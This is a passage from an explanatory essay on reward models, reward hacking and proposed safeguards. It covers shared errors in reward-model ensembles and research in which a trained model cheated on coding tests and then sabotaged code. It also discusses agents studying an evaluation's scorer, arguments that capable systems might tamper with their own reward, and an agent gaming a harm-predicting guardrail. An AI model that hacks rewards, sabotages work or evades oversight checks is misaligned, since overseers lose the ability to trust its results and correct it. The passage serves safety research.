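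They also used a reward model of this kind to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a blind test on 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original model's 31%, and called the rest ties. These are the only human judgements in the three experiments. Because the test compared the trained model only with the original, it doesn't show whether an ordinary reward model would have produced the same improvement.

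*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on the same data and found that none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and methods that kept the starting model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to judge answers. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They measured only the quality of the estimates and didn't train any language models on the resulting rewards.

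### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Suppose member $i$ gives an answer the score

$$r_i = r^* + c + e_i$$

where $r^*$ is the reward the answer deserves, $c$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is an error of its own. Averaging over many members removes the individual errors and leaves $r^* + c$. The variance depends only on the individual errors, so a variance penalty takes no account of $c$ either.

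For example, suppose a short answer has a true reward of 0.7 and a padded one 0.4, but all ten members of the ensemble add 0.4 for the padding. They all score the padded answer 0.8 and the short one 0.7, so the average, the lowest score and every variance penalty favour the padded answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states that the lowest-score rule prevents this kind of failure provided that at least one member does not overestimate the true reward.

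Eisenstein and colleagues warned in 2024 that members of an ensemble can share failure modes, and later measurements suggest that the problem is common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined panels of language models that judge answers. Two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed increased the panel's effective size by only 0.11 of a judge. If the errors in numerical scores had a correlation of 0.24, averaging the scores of even an unlimited number of members would leave 24% of a single member's error variance.

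On one standard benchmark, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 319 items. On 150 of these, removing one group of similar judges would have corrected the verdict. But the researchers knew the right answers, and a developer without those answers wouldn't know which group to remove.

Disagreement can also mislead a developer who treats it as noise. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training that discards the answers on which judges disagree most, and warns that this could remove cases in which one judge has correctly noticed a safety problem that the others missed. It recommends a separate audit of any model trained this way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says developers should measure how judges' errors are related on answers the trained model can produce, instead of assuming that judges from different companies err independently.

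The formal results apply directly here. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers in most comparisons. They may value the extra detail, or they may be skimming and taking length as a sign of effort. If both explanations predict the same comparisons, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them at their prior value, however many comparisons the developers collect. The reward model's uncertainty about its score can fall almost to zero while the reason for the annotators' preference remains unresolved.

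Reward models trained on the same comparisons can share errors, so adding more of them to an ensemble does not provide decoupled feedback. The majority-vote theorem requires a limit on the number of false readings, but a shared error can make every reading false. Decoupled feedback would have to come from a source with different errors, such as running the code or asking an expert who has time to check.

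### Whether training on reward produces an agent that seeks it

So far, the comparison with the observed-reward agent has concerned the training signal. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Cohen discussed in his interview, rejects the further claim that the trained model pursues a high score. A robot rewarded for baking may acquire a tendency to bake without pursuing the number its reward sensor produces.

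This matters most for tampering that never happened in training. The observed-reward agent calculates the reward it would observe in the shower and goes there if the expected gain is large enough. If a robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has never entered the shower, the reading there has never shaped its behaviour, so it goes only if something else it has learned leads it there.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned neither to collect coins nor to seek reward. The observed reward was correct, but the agent did worse than an ideal maximiser of that reward would have.

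The self-grading models also fit Turner's account, since they had often given themselves high grades before training reinforced the habit. But the objection does not protect against reward hacking, because a model can learn to exploit a grader through repeated reinforcement even if it has no concept of reward as a goal.

Anthropic's work on reward hacking supports both halves of this assessment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still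 learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

An observed-reward agent would have cheated in either case, and would have had reason to sabotage anything only if that raised its reward. The instructions changed what the model learned from rewarded cheating, which fits Turner's view that reward alone does not determine a trained model's goals. This offers developers little reassurance, because the goals the model acquired were in some respects worse than a simple desire for high scores.

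More capable systems may pay closer attention to how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed mainly driven to understand the evaluation's scorer. This is evidence of behaviour directed at scoring, though an agent may study a scorer for reasons other than a lasting desire for reward.

Bengio and colleagues argue that sufficient understanding could close the gap between the two accounts. They compare an AI system to a bear cub that is trained to do tricks for fish. As a strong adult, it may realise it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. Similarly, a system that has never tampered with its reward could realise that every past success ended with a high number in a particular memory location. If it then had the chance to write that number itself, they argue, doing so would be the correct generalisation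 from its training.

Bengio and colleagues then follow the argument of the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne and reach the same conclusion. They add that some frontier models have already shown weak forms of reward tampering in scenarios designed to elicit it.

If an agent does maximise long-run reward, the argument follows from the theory of the observed-reward agent, given the assumptions about the agent's abilities and opportunities. Bengio and colleagues also assume that a trained agent will keep trying to maximise the reward it anticipates, which Turner disputes. Their own coin example shows that a system may generalise to pursuing something else. The experiments described here do not show which outcome is more likely as systems become more capable, because none establishes what the model was ultimately pursuing.

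### A Bayesian predictor that is not an agent

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building a system with no reward to seek. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses those theories to give the probability that a statement is true or an event will happen. In its Bayesian form, the system keeps a probability for each theory and averages their predictions. It treats evidence as the true-reward agent does, but doesn't then choose the action with the highest expected reward.

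A predictor can still influence the world through its answers. A forecast that a candidate will win might change the election, and a system trained on whether its forecasts came true could learn to make them come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the predictor on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world. They also suggest having it predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no effect, much as the counterfactual agent relied on what the mother would have said.

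One proposal is to use the predictor as a guardrail for a separate agent. Before the agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Because any definition of harm may be ambiguous, the check would cover every plausible interpretation of the safety rules.

The six-state example shows how this differs from the true-reward agent. With the 171 possibilities equally likely, the true-reward agent goes to state 6 because it has the highest expected true reward, even though its reading has a 15/171 (about 8.8%) chance of being false. If false readings counted as harm, a guardrail with a 5% limit would block this choice, but one with a 10% limit would allow it. The predictor gains nothing by misreporting the probability, but that probability still depends on its prior, and further readings in the six states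 would not correct it.

Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the unique best solution of its training problem. That would reduce calculation errors, but it cannot help the system tell apart two theories that predict the same data. The paper sets out a research plan and argues for the design without equations.

Critics have long doubted that non-agentic AI would stay separate from agentic AI. Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which predates this proposal, that systems which act for themselves would have an economic advantage over those that only advise people. He also argued that they would learn better, because they could choose which data to collect and which calculations to make. If he is right, developers will be under pressure to connect a good predictor to something that acts on its answers.

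The guardrail is partly a response to this pressure, on the assumption that some developers will build agents anyway. It also brings back a version of the original problem, because an agent trained to get its actions approved would have the predictor's estimate as part of its observed reward. The agent would then gain from any action whose harm the predictor underestimated.
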